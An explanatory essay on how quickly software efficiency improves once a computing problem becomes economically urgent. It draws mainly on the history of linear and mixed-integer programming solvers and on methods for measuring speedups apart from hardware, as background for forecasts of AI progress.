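# How quickly software becomes more efficient once a computing problem is economically urgent

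## What software efficiency gains are and why forecasters study them

A software efficiency gain is a fall in the computation needed for a fixed task, at fixed quality, that comes from better software and not from faster hardware. Some of these gains are very large. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) reports a test of three versions of CPLEX, a commercial program for linear programming, on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Linear programming finds the best value of a linear objective, such as total cost, subject to linear constraints, such as the capacity of each factory. On the same computer, with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor, the 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve the model, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. Changes in the software alone therefore made solving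 the model about 43,500 times faster.

The gain on one model is weak evidence of the typical gain. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports an average machine-independent gain in linear programming of about 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, less than a tenth of the gain on the production-planning model.

People who forecast AI progress study past gains in software efficiency because AI systems are software too. If that software could become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, existing computers could train and run far more capable systems than they do now. Forecasters estimate how abruptly this might happen partly from how software in other fields improved once people invested money and effort in it.

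### Algorithm, implementation and hardware

A program's running time is roughly a product:

running time = steps in the method × machine operations per step × time per operation

The algorithm, or method of solution, determines the number of steps. The implementation, the code that carries out the method, largely determines how many machine operations each step requires. The hardware determines how long an operation takes. Running time is the product of these three quantities, so improvements in them multiply.

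*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how software and hardware gains multiply. The example comes from mixed-integer programming (MIP), which is linear programming with the added condition that some variables must be whole numbers. This condition makes the problems much harder, because a solver has to work through a branching tree of smaller problems. On a test problem named bell5, an old solver examined 687,056 points of the tree and a new one examined 915, about 750 times fewer. The new solver also ran on a newer computer, of a type that ran unchanged code about 20 times faster. Multiplying 750 by 20 gives 15,000, close to the 13,700-fold fall in running time that Koch and colleagues measured.

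Implementation can matter as much as the method. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives times for multiplying two 4096-by-4096 tables of numbers by the schoolbook rule, which requires about 69 billion multiplications. A version in Python took 21,042 seconds. A version in C, with the loops reordered and the compiler's optimization settings switched on, did the same arithmetic in 55 seconds, 385 times faster.

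The line between an algorithm and its implementation is blurry. All three versions of CPLEX in the production-planning test used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, but developers had greatly improved the linear algebra inside it. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), a review of where computing speed can come from as transistors stop shrinking, lists software and algorithms separately. The distinction matters less for a forecast of total efficiency, since both kinds of improvement cut the computation a task needs.

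### Speedup, doubling time, slack and urgency

The speedup factor is the old running time divided by the new running time, on the same machine and the same problem instances. An instance is one particular problem with its numbers filled in, such as Bixby's production-planning model.

The doubling time is the time in which software efficiency doubles:

doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log₂(speedup factor)

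Suppose a delivery company's route-planning program took 80 minutes to plan a set of routes in 2010, and its 2020 successor takes 2.5 minutes for the same routes on the same computer. The speedup factor is 80 ÷ 2.5 = 32, or 2⁵, so efficiency doubled five times in ten years, and the doubling time is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years. For the production-planning model, the same formula gives 15 years ÷ 15.4 doublings, or just under one year.

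A doubling time is an average, so it doesn't show by itself whether progress was steady or came in a jump. The delivery company would get the same two-year doubling time if the whole improvement had come in a single release in 2019.

Algorithmic slack is the factor by which better software could still reduce the computing resources a task needs, whether or not anyone yet knows how. It usually becomes apparent only in hindsight. In 1988 CPLEX had a slack of at least 43,500 on the production-planning model, yet Bixby recalls a perception in the mid-1980s that linear programming software had progressed about as far as it could. Sometimes the hardware's peak speed lets forecasters put a limit on part of the slack in advance. Schardl's 55-second program ran at 0.3 percent of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, so better coding of the schoolbook rule could speed it up by at most a further factor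 of about 330. The peak rate does not limit the additional gain that might come from a method with fewer multiplications.

A computing problem becomes economically urgent when faster solutions become much more valuable to someone. The evidence for this is spending, contracts, new competitors or prizes. A problem can be famous among researchers for decades without being urgent in this sense.

### Three sources of slack

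Some slack exists because nobody has had the necessary idea, and although money may make such an idea more likely, nobody can plan when it will come. According to Bixby's history, practitioners in the mid-1980s considered LP a mature field after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex algorithm. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a very different method that was both fast in theory and usable in practice. His paper revived work on LP, including work on the simplex algorithm. Users waited years for the benefit, however. AT&T largely failed to sell a system based on Karmarkar's method, and OB1, the leading early program of the new type, became generally available only around 1991. The idea was also less new than it first seemed, as researchers soon connected it with earlier work on barrier methods.

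Other slack consists of published ideas that nobody has built into widely used programs. MIP had a great deal of it. Theorists produced a steady stream of relevant results from the mid-1960s to the late 1990s, and in the 1980s two teams modified commercial programs to show that some of the ideas worked on real problems. Vendors nevertheless kept the basic MIP methods of the 1970s. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as they could, and the new version was more than ten times faster than the one before. Programmers can clear such a backlog quickly once someone pays for the work, because much of the research is already done.

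Some ideas also help only on larger computers or larger problems. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to handle n items and a new one takes 1,000 × n. The new method is ten times slower with 100 items, so programmers would have no reason to use it at that size, but it is a thousand times faster with a million items. In LP, the best method can depend on the type of machine. Programmers have spread barrier methods across many processor cores very effectively but have had essentially no success doing so with the simplex algorithm, so barrier methods increasingly outperform simplex on large problems as chips gain cores.

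AI may have a lot of this scale-dependent slack. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines the training of language models and finds that improvements that help equally at every scale add up to only a small gain. Its experiments test whether the largest historical gains came from changes that help more as computation grows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the same question about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. The answer affects forecasts because, if most gains are adaptations to bigger machines, extra researchers with the same machines will find smaller gains than the historical record suggests.

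### The forecasting question

If software usually had a lot of room for efficiency gains when a problem became urgent, and new funding led to those gains quickly, AI software might improve abruptly under heavy investment. If gains came steadily, or came before the problem mattered much to anyone, the historical record gives little reason to expect an abrupt improvement in AI.

Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for a state in which existing computers would suffice for a capability if the software were better. In chess, for example, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that the much later program Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, and puts the overhang in chess at about ten years.

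A software overhang is a stock of software improvements that people know of or could easily find but do not yet use. The MIP results that vendors did not use before 1998 are an example.

A discontinuity is a sudden jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for such jumps in the ratings of the best chess programs. It finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years. An overhang need not end in a discontinuity, because programmers may work through the stock of possible improvements slowly. Researchers disagree about whether AI software could make such a jump.

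### Grace's survey of six domains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) was the first systematic attempt to study how software improves across different fields. Katja Grace wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to learn about a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and so become better at improving it. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably double in performance in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also warned that past rates may be a poor guide, because advanced AI would attract more investment and might do research more productively than people do.

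| Domain | Pace of overall progress | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Nearly all, since hardware changed little |
| Chess and Go programs | About 50 rating points a year in chess; about one handicap stone a year in Go | Roughly half, with noisy estimates |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, since computing power also grew ten-thousandfold |
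| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half |
| Operations research, including MIP | Some MIP programs doubled in speed each year | All of the MIP figure, from tests on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks | Not separated |

Grace estimates that, overall, software gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. In terms of doublings, this means that if better hardware doubled performance ten times in some period, better software would have added another five to ten doublings, multiplying performance by 32 to 1,024.

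Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over a scale of years, with some exceptions. Nearly all of the progress in chess programs between 2006 and 2013 came from a jump in 2008. In image recognition, Geoffrey Hinton's team won a 2012 contest with an error rate of about 15 percent when others were at 25 percent. Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the team's technique, said it was an old one and credited the win to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors. Results can therefore improve suddenly through an idea that has been available for years.

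Solving times also tended to fall faster for hard problems than for easy ones. In the SAT competitions, the time needed for practical and handcrafted problems fell by about 24 percent a year for those that at first took more than 100 seconds, and by 9 percent for those that took under a second. An average speedup therefore depends on the mix of problems in the test.

The choice of domains is a larger weakness. Grace looked where progress was easy to measure, and people are more likely to publish figures for software that has improved a lot. Grace flags the MIP and physics results for this reason, and also discusses a production-planning problem whose dates and yearly speedups match Bixby's 43,500-fold example, judging it "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups." Competitions give sounder evidence because the organizers plan the test before anyone knows the results, and the SAT competitions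 show much slower progress than the retrospective SAT comparisons.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* offers little evidence on whether urgency speeds up progress, because Grace mostly measured outputs; data on researchers' time and money were hard to find. A reader commenting on the report's online announcement suggested a case where the urgency is plain, the competition among Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft to run JavaScript in web pages faster. On one benchmark and the same hardware, a browser from July 2012 was 134 times faster than one from September 2002, a doubling time of about 1.4 years. This is a single benchmark, and another reader suspected that much of the gain came from applying well-known techniques to a new technology.

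The data in Grace's report stop in 2013, before most of the modern growth of AI. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50-to-100-percent estimate "with low confidence" and notes that machine learning had since sped up. Later studies suggest that the range across fields is wider. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reviews this literature, says that some domains stagnate while others improve rapidly. Grace's estimate implies that hardware accounted for half to two-thirds of total progress. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in fields including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, which leaves 6 to 51 percent for software and everything else.

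## Measuring a software speedup apart from faster hardware

The speedup factor depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. The study of LP and MIP solvers by Koch and colleagues reports results for several alternative setups. Its main estimate is that, between about 2001 and 2020, better software made LP solving about 9 times faster and MIP solving about 50 times faster. But on one standard set of MIP problems, the software speedup ranges from 37 to 8,125 times, depending on how unsolved problems are handled.

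### Obtaining the programs

Getting a working copy of the old program can be the hardest step. Licenses expire, companies change hands, and old programs may not run on new operating systems. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) describes trying to rerun SIP, an academic MIP solver from the 1990s. The researchers had its source code, but SIP relied on CPLEX 5.0 to solve its linear programs. All licenses for that version had expired, and IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, would not release it because of the legal work involved. A former SIP developer at IBM eventually recompiled the solver for them. On 56 of the 59 test instances, it examined exactly as many nodes of the search tree as the original had, which is good evidence that they were testing the same program.

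With help from the vendors, Koch and colleagues compared two old MIP solvers, CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), with three new ones, CPLEX 12.10, Xpress 8.11 and Gurobi 9.0. For LP they added an old and a new version of MOSEK and a new solver, COPT. They ran every solver on its default settings. Twenty years was close to the longest span they could test, because the old programs already failed to run on one of their newer systems.

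When several solvers are available, a researcher has to decide which one represents the state of the art. The leading commercial solvers can have nearly equal average times and still differ by a factor of 1,000 on a single instance. Koch and colleagues therefore compared "virtual best" solvers, using the fastest time from any old solver and the fastest time from any new solver on each instance. If one old solver takes 400 seconds and another takes 90, the old time is 90 seconds.

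The virtual best measures the progress of a whole field rather than of any one product. A user could match it only by running every solver at once or always guessing the right one. It also slightly favors the side with more attempts. In the MIP comparison that was the new side, which had three solvers to the old side's two. Each new solver also ran twice, once on a single processor core and once on up to eight. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that recomputes current test results, also calculates a virtual best solver, but uses the gap between it and an actual solver as a sign of how much that solver could still improve.

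### Running both on one machine, and testing the hardware separately

Koch and colleagues ran both generations of software on the same desktop computer, which had an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor. Run times still vary because modern processors change speed with their workload, and the team warns that variation of 25 percent or more is common. A measured speedup of 1.2 may therefore be noise, but a speedup of 50 is far larger than this variation.

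Researchers can measure the software gain by running old and new versions of a program on one machine. To compare it with the hardware gain, they must also run one unchanged program on an old computer and a new one. Koch and colleagues found a working Pentium III from around 2001 and ran two such tests. In the first, the barrier code of CPLEX 7 solved 33 linear programs an average of 21 times faster on the new machine, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. The second used CPLEX's network simplex code, a specialized method for problems such as routing goods at least cost. This code had apparently not changed in two decades, since the old and new versions took the same number of steps on every instance. Its average time over 16 problems was 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 seconds on the new one, a factor of about 20.

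The factor of 20 applies to one program running on an otherwise idle machine. When the team kept the other cores busy, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the hardware gain fell to a factor of about 9.5. Clock speed rose only about fourfold, from 870 MHz to 3.6 GHz, so it would have been a poor substitute for the test.

Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speedups of about 180 times for LP and 1,000 times for MIP. Later writers sometimes quote only such totals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Koch and colleagues, among others, for MIP speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, including hardware gains. In the Koch study, software accounts for less than two of the three orders of magnitude in the average MIP speedup.

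### Choosing instances and a time limit

For MIP, Koch and colleagues used 339 instances from three editions of MIPLIB, the field's standard library of test problems. They left out instances that both generations of solvers solved too quickly to time accurately, and instances that no new solver could finish in six hours. Both exclusions tend to raise the measured gain. The second removes problems on which solvers improved too little to finish within the limit, including five from the 2003 edition that remained unsolved despite substantial effort.

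The researcher also needs a time limit, because some runs would otherwise last for years. Koch and colleagues began with two hours and later extended the limit to 24. The extension made little difference to the old solvers' results, since most instances were either solved within two hours or still unsolved after 24, and only 14 fell in between.

A time limit caps the speedup a test can measure. If the limit is one hour and the new program takes 10 seconds, the test can't show a factor above 360, no matter how long the old program would have taken. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that one version of SIP solved only 13 of 87 instances within an hour but scored as only 4.9 times slower than its 2012 successor, because the time limit capped the score at five. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that MIP software doubled in speed every 13 months on 1,892 problems,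 and calls the estimate conservative because older solvers would have hit the time limit more often.

### Deciding how to count unsolved instances

The simplest rule is to keep only the instances that both generations of software solved. In the Koch study, that left 56 of 60 LP instances, which gave the factor of 9, and 105 of 339 MIP instances, which gave the factor of 50. The rule favors the old programs because it discards the problems they did worst on.

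Another rule counts each unsolved instance as if it had finished exactly at the time limit. A harsher version multiplies the limit by a penalty: a "PAR10" score counts a timeout as ten times the limit, and a "PAR100" score as a hundred times. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to the 240 instances of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set:

| How a timeout counts | Software factor, 1-hour limit | Software factor, 24-hour limit |
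|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in every cell. Over two decades, the lowest figure corresponds to MIP software doubling in speed every 3.8 years, and the highest to a doubling every 1.5 years. Koch and colleagues treat the large numbers as a warning and point out that PAR scores do not really measure speedups.

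The study reports two results side by side. On instances that both generations could solve, the software speedup was a factor of 50, which implies that speed doubled about every 3.5 years. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 benchmark instances, or 62 percent, within a day on the modern computer. (One passage of the study gives 156, but only 149 matches the percentage.) The new solvers finished these 149 instances in 104 seconds on average. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of 830, but that number has little meaning because nobody knows whether the old solvers would have needed two days or a thousand years.

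AI forecasters also cite these results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* quotes the factors of 9 and 50 as evidence of how much algorithms contribute to progress in computing. The factor of 50 covers only the minority of MIP instances that were already solvable in 2001, so it leaves out what Koch and colleagues consider the most impressive part of the progress.

### Averaging with a geometric mean

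The arithmetic mean of speedup factors can make each of two programs look faster than the other. Suppose a new program is ten times faster than the old one on problem A and ten times slower on problem B. Its speedup factors are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so the new program seems about five times faster. Swapping the programs gives the same mean, so the old program seems about five times faster too. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, avoids this contradiction. Here it is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, which correctly shows no overall difference. *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarizing computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for ratios for this reason. The geometric mean also suits forecasting, because using it is equivalent to averaging the number of doublings in speed on each problem.

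Very short runs can still distort a geometric mean. A fall from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds counts as a tenfold gain, though no user would notice it. Researchers in this field therefore add a constant, the shift s, to every time before averaging, and subtract it afterwards:

shifted geometric mean = [(t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

Koch and colleagues used a shift of one second. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University who has run public comparisons of solvers for more than two decades, typically uses ten seconds, as he explains in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019).

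The geometric mean also explains the regular steps in the table of penalties. If the old program times out on a share f of the instances and the new one on none, raising the penalty tenfold multiplies the reported factor by about 10^f. With f between 0.6 and 0.8, each step is a factor of four to six, as in the table. The size of the step depends on how many instances the old solvers failed to finish, not on how close they came to finishing.

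A geometric mean doesn't predict the saving for a particular user. A company that solves the same mix of problems every night should compare total running times, which depend mostly on its slowest problems.

### Why hard instances gain most

Koch and colleagues timed nine MIP instances with old software on an old computer and new software on a new one. The total speedup ranged from 33 to 43,725 times. If faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 20 in each case, the speedup from software ranged from less than 2 to more than 2,000 times.

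Part of the difference comes from coarse timing. If an old solver needs five seconds and the researcher can time runs only to the nearest second, the largest measurable gain is fivefold. Easy problems also leave less work to remove, because a MIP solver's search tree can grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose each level of the tree doubles the number of smaller problems, and a new technique halves the number of levels. A ten-level tree then shrinks from about 1,000 endpoints to 32, a 32-fold gain, while a forty-level tree shrinks from about a trillion to about a million, a millionfold gain.

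Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much the Gurobi solver gains from presolve, which simplifies a problem before the main search begins. Switching presolve off made Gurobi 1.58 times slower across 2,930 problems, but 4.89 times slower across the 486 problems on which the slower of the two versions took at least 1,000 seconds.

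Their method of sorting problems by the slower of the two programs' times is also worth copying, because it treats both programs alike. A solver's time on a problem depends partly on luck, and even listing the same constraints in a different order can change it greatly. If researchers pick out the problems that were slow for the old program, they will include many on which it was unlucky, and almost any other program will look faster on that set.

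When Koch, Martin and Pfetsch moved the solver SIP to a computer about 30 times faster, it solved only five more instances within an hour. Koch and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which better algorithms first make an instance solvable, then algorithms and hardware both speed up solving it, and once it is easy, most further gains come from hardware.

### Other errors and their signs

Developers test their programs on public instances, so the programs can become faster on those instances than on others. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that vendors did considerable tuning on MIPLIB, which favors the newer solvers in their study. Testing on hidden instances can reveal this problem. In an update of *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2026) compares LP solvers on 49 public instances and on a full set that adds 16 hidden ones. OptVerse, which he calls "the AI code", took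 1.45 times as long as the leader, COPT, on the public instances and 1.76 times as long on the full set.

Another check is to reorder the rows and columns of a problem, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. In late 2025, OptVerse averaged 117 seconds on MIPLIB 2017 and COPT averaged 133. After Mittelmann reshuffled the instances with a new random seed, OptVerse averaged 173 seconds and COPT 101. The solver versions may have changed between the two tests, so the reshuffling might not explain the whole reversal.

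The choice of test instances can mislead even without tuning. In 2018 Gurobi advertised its solver as 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress on what appeared to be the official MIPLIB 2017 benchmark. The company had picked 99 of the 240 instances itself. It retracted the claim and apologized in a statement that Mittelmann reproduces. Benchmark libraries also have a milder bias, because people tend to submit problems that gave them trouble. If a speedup shrinks sharply on a test set that somebody else chose, selection is a likely cause.

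The 2018 dispute also made recent progress harder to measure. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports that the owners of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that he remove their results, and that Gurobi withdrew in 2024. Gurobi says that the test sets are too small and that over-tuned solvers are hard to detect.

Old code that cannot use new processors creates a different problem. The old MIP solvers in the Koch study could use only one core, while the new ones could use eight, so the factor of 50 includes the benefit of software written for multicore chips. An earlier paper by Koch, Martin and Pfetsch put the average gain from running on several cores at roughly threefold. If that held in the Koch study, the gain on a single core would be nearer 17 than 50. Reporting single-core and multicore results separately would show the difference. Graphics processors (GPUs) widen the gap,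 since older solvers can't use them. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) compared current solvers on one machine with both a capable conventional processor and a GPU, and capped every solver at ten threads, or parallel streams of work.

A program that runs out of memory crashes or rejects the problem rather than running slowly. The old solvers could address at most 4 GB. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that needed about 256 GB. No program could solve it when it appeared in 2008. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and about a decade later newer software on a much larger machine took 16.5 hours. The combined gain from software and hardware since 2009 is about 200-fold, but the gain since 2008 has no finite value because there is no running time from that year.

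### A checklist for published speedup claims

1. Did both programs run on the same machine, or does the figure include faster hardware?
2. Could the old program use that machine's cores and memory?
3. Who chose the instances, and could the developers tune their programs on them?
4. What was the time limit, and what share of the instances did each program solve?
5. How does the average treat timeouts?
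6. Is the figure a geometric mean over many instances, or one impressive case?
7. Does it compare the first and last versions directly, or multiply the gains of successive releases?

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on mixed-integer programming (MIP), cites a 780,000-fold software speedup between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold hardware speedup between 1993 and 2015, and multiplies them to get about 450 billion. The hardware figure looks far too high for a single program. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that machines became a thousand times faster up to about 2001, and they measured a further factor of 20 by 2020, for a total of 20,000 over a longer period. The 570,000 figure probably counts machines with many processors, which a solver from 1991 could not have used. If so, running the old and new programs would not have shown a 450-billion-fold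 speedup.

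## Linear and integer programming: gains in fields thought mature

Linear programming software sped up after Karmarkar's paper revived research in a field that many people thought was finished. Mixed-integer programming software stagnated for longer, until the late 1990s.

### How LP solvers work

Suppose a bakery earns $20 on each tray of bread and $30 on each tray of cakes. Every tray uses one bag of flour. A tray of bread needs one hour in the oven and a tray of cakes needs two. The bakery has 100 bags of flour and 160 oven hours a week. On a graph of bread against cakes, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape whose corners are no production, 100 trays of bread, 80 trays of cakes, and a mix of 40 trays of bread and 60 of cakes. In a problem like this, at least one of the best plans always lies at a corner.

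The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better neighboring corner. In the bakery it might go from no production to 80 trays of cakes, worth $2,400, and then to the mix, worth $2,600. Both neighbors of the mix are worth less, so the mix is the best plan. Real problems have thousands of variables and far too many corners to list. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The method usually takes far fewer steps.

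Interior-point methods move through the inside of the shape. The most common kind, the barrier method, adds a penalty that rises steeply near the edges, then gradually weakens that penalty as the solution approaches the best plan. Each step takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a large system of linear equations, but a solver needs few steps. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) describes a 1989 calculation in which a barrier program took 31 steps on a problem with 45,083 variables.

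A barrier method stops very close to the best plan but usually not at a corner. Commercial solvers therefore add a final stage called crossover, which finds a corner solution. The simplex method can restart quickly from a corner after a small change to the problem, and MIP solvers depend on such restarts.

### Why LP looked finished

Bixby's 2012 history describes a burst of progress in LP codes in the early 1970s, after which their basic algorithms stayed more or less constant until the mid-1980s. Programmers wrote most of these codes in assembly language and tuned them closely to one type of mainframe. On a set of small test problems, LINDO, a leading LP program for early personal computers, took about 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe code, MPSX/370. The mainframe itself was roughly 15 times faster than the PC, so software accounted for the remaining factor of about 11. Comparisons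 like this supported the view that the mainframe codes were mature.

Users were not satisfied, however. Companies had found many uses for LP in the 1970s, and funding was widely available, but Bixby recalls that applications took three or four years to build and often disappointed. Researchers working on the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, complained that linear programs with roughly 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables took almost three hours to solve, if they could be solved at all. People called the field mature because they expected little further improvement, and investors and funders acted on that expectation. Bixby sought research funding for LP computation in 1987 and 1988 but got none, and in 1988 he cofounded the company CPLEX Optimization instead.

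### What brought new effort

In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. His method was too slow to use, but the interior-point method in Karmarkar's 1984 paper was practical, which gave researchers a reason to reconsider whether the field was mature.

AT&T, Karmarkar's employer, turned the method into a product called KORBX, which combined several versions of it with an eight-processor computer. The hardware alone cost just under $2 million, according to its manufacturer's statement in Tech Monitor. In *The AT&T KORBX System*, Cheng, Houck and colleagues (1989) compared KORBX with MINOS, a simplex program from Stanford University, running each on one processor of the same machine. KORBX took 30 seconds against 26 on one small problem, but was 136 times faster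 on a problem with 19,020 variables. AT&T ran this test itself and had written critical parts of KORBX in assembly language for that machine, so the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. It still showed that simplex programs had serious weaknesses on large problems. On one financial problem, MPSX, another simplex program, took 100,000 steps without leaving its starting corner, which can happen when many constraints meet at one point and the program keeps changing its description of the corner instead of moving. KORBX solved the problem in 12 minutes.

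Personal computers made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. Bixby began writing an LP program for his classes in 1983, after IBM introduced its PC. A software company then asked him to supply an LP code for its planning product, and the oil company Amoco became the code's first customer in 1987.

Airlines provided difficult problems and a commercial reason to solve them. In the late 1980s United Airlines had a model for assigning aircraft types to flights, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. John Gregory of the supercomputer maker Cray Research told Bixby that United would buy computers if someone could solve it. The model was probably solvable, but too slowly for the airline's purposes. Bixby's slides call it "unsolvable", but a problem with exactly the same dimensions appears in the KORBX tests. The customer reported that MPSX took 500 minutes to solve that problem and KORBX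 took 23. The airline could also cut the MPSX time at least sixfold by supplying a good starting solution.

The first version of CPLEX ran on United's model for seven hours on a Cray computer without finding even a permitted plan. Gregory then solved it in 20 minutes with the barrier program OB1 and advised Bixby to give up on simplex. Bixby's team instead tried the dual simplex method, which approaches the answer through the linear program's dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The team also adopted steepest-edge pricing, which chooses the next edge by comparing the gain per unit of distance traveled. The older rule compares the gain per unit of the variable being increased, so the units used can lead to a poor choice.

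By the time of CPLEX 3.0, in 1994, one program on one workstation gave these times for United's model:

| Method in CPLEX 3.0 | Time to solve (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex (the original form) | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex with the older edge rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex with steepest-edge pricing | 273 |

The best method was about 100 times faster than primal simplex. Karmarkar's challenge led to large gains from the dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke had published 40 years earlier, in 1954. Until then, developers had used it almost exclusively inside MIP solvers.

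American Airlines offered an even larger problem in 1989, a crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 12,753,313 variables. Bixby and his collaborators solved it with a technique called sifting. They started with a small selection of the variables, solved that smaller problem, used the result to find omitted variables that could improve the solution, added some of those, and repeated. Their program never worked with more than 45,083 variables at once, about 0.35 percent of the total, and it finished in 247 seconds on a Cray supercomputer.

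Speed alone did not always bring customers. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver that was about 40 times faster than IBM's competing product, OSL. Newer hardware contributed a factor of three or four, parallel code on eight processors a factor of four or five, and a better way of ordering the equations another three or four. Airlines still kept OSL. Then American Airlines and US Air considered a merger, which created an urgent need to evaluate a combined fleet. OSL took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes, which gave CPLEX its breakthrough with the airlines.

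The financial stakes could be large. Delta Air Lines expected a 1994 optimization project to save it $300 million over three years, according to *Thanks a Billion!* (1998), a list of savings compiled by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

### The 3,300-fold gain from 1988 to 2004

Bixby's average LP software gain of about 3,300-fold over these 16 years implies a doubling time of:

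16 years ÷ log₂(3,300) = 16 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 1.4 years

He estimated that hardware became about 1,600 times faster over the same period, doubling in speed every 1.5 years. Software and hardware together therefore made LP solving about 5.3 million times faster, enough to cut two months of computation to about one second.

The software figure compares primal simplex at the start with whichever of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier was fastest on each model at the end. Like a virtual best solver, it includes the benefit of having several methods available.

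Besides the dual simplex method and steepest-edge pricing, Bixby credits two advances in linear algebra. One was faster handling of sparse data. In a typical large model each constraint involves only a few variables, so nearly all entries in the constraint table are zero, and a good program avoids storing or processing them. The other was better Cholesky factorization, which barrier methods use to solve their equations. Factorization turns some zeros into nonzero numbers, which add work at every later stage. Ordering the equations well greatly reduces how many appear.

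Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby that found an average LP software gain of only 2.3-fold between 1997 and 2001 on 677 models, a doubling time of about 3.3 years. For models with more than 500,000 constraints, the gain was over 20-fold. If the test sets are roughly comparable, most of the progress on typical models came before 1997, while progress on the largest models remained fast.

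### Did LP stop improving after 2004?

In 2012 Bixby wrote that there had been "essentially no improvements" in the standard LP algorithms since 2004. In a 2022 lecture he said that this pause lasted until about 2015, and that simplex algorithms then became about three times faster on large models over seven years. Koch and colleagues, however, found a ninefold software gain between about 2001 and 2020.

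Part of the difference arises because the old solvers in the Koch study date from 2000 to 2003, so its comparison includes some of the progress before Bixby's pause. Bixby's earlier study put the LP software gain up to 2001 at about a thousandfold, and his later figure for 2004 was 3,300, which suggests a roughly threefold gain in between. Multiplying that by the threefold gain after 2015 gives nine. The exact match is partly luck, since the figures are rounded and come from different models, but the calculation shows that a long pause and a ninefold gain are compatible.

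The two measurements also cover different things. Koch and colleagues used virtual best solvers, and they note that a given algorithm in a given solver often had not become faster, although the best available choice had. Their total also includes gains from multicore code and better presolve, even if the core algorithm is unchanged.

A ninefold gain over about 20 years gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, more than four times as long as in Bixby's earlier period. Solvers improved more slowly even though some users still needed faster ones. About 2 percent of practical MIP problems were still held up by linear programs that were too hard. In one scheduling model Bixby describes, the first linear program alone took 18 hours, and the solver needed 92 days to find a usable schedule.

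### LP on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) contain thousands of small cores that perform the same operation on different data. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading LP or MIP solvers used them in 2020. Gurobi's explanation in 2023, cited by Huang and colleagues, was that GPUs handle sparse linear algebra poorly and that the branches of a MIP search require different calculations.

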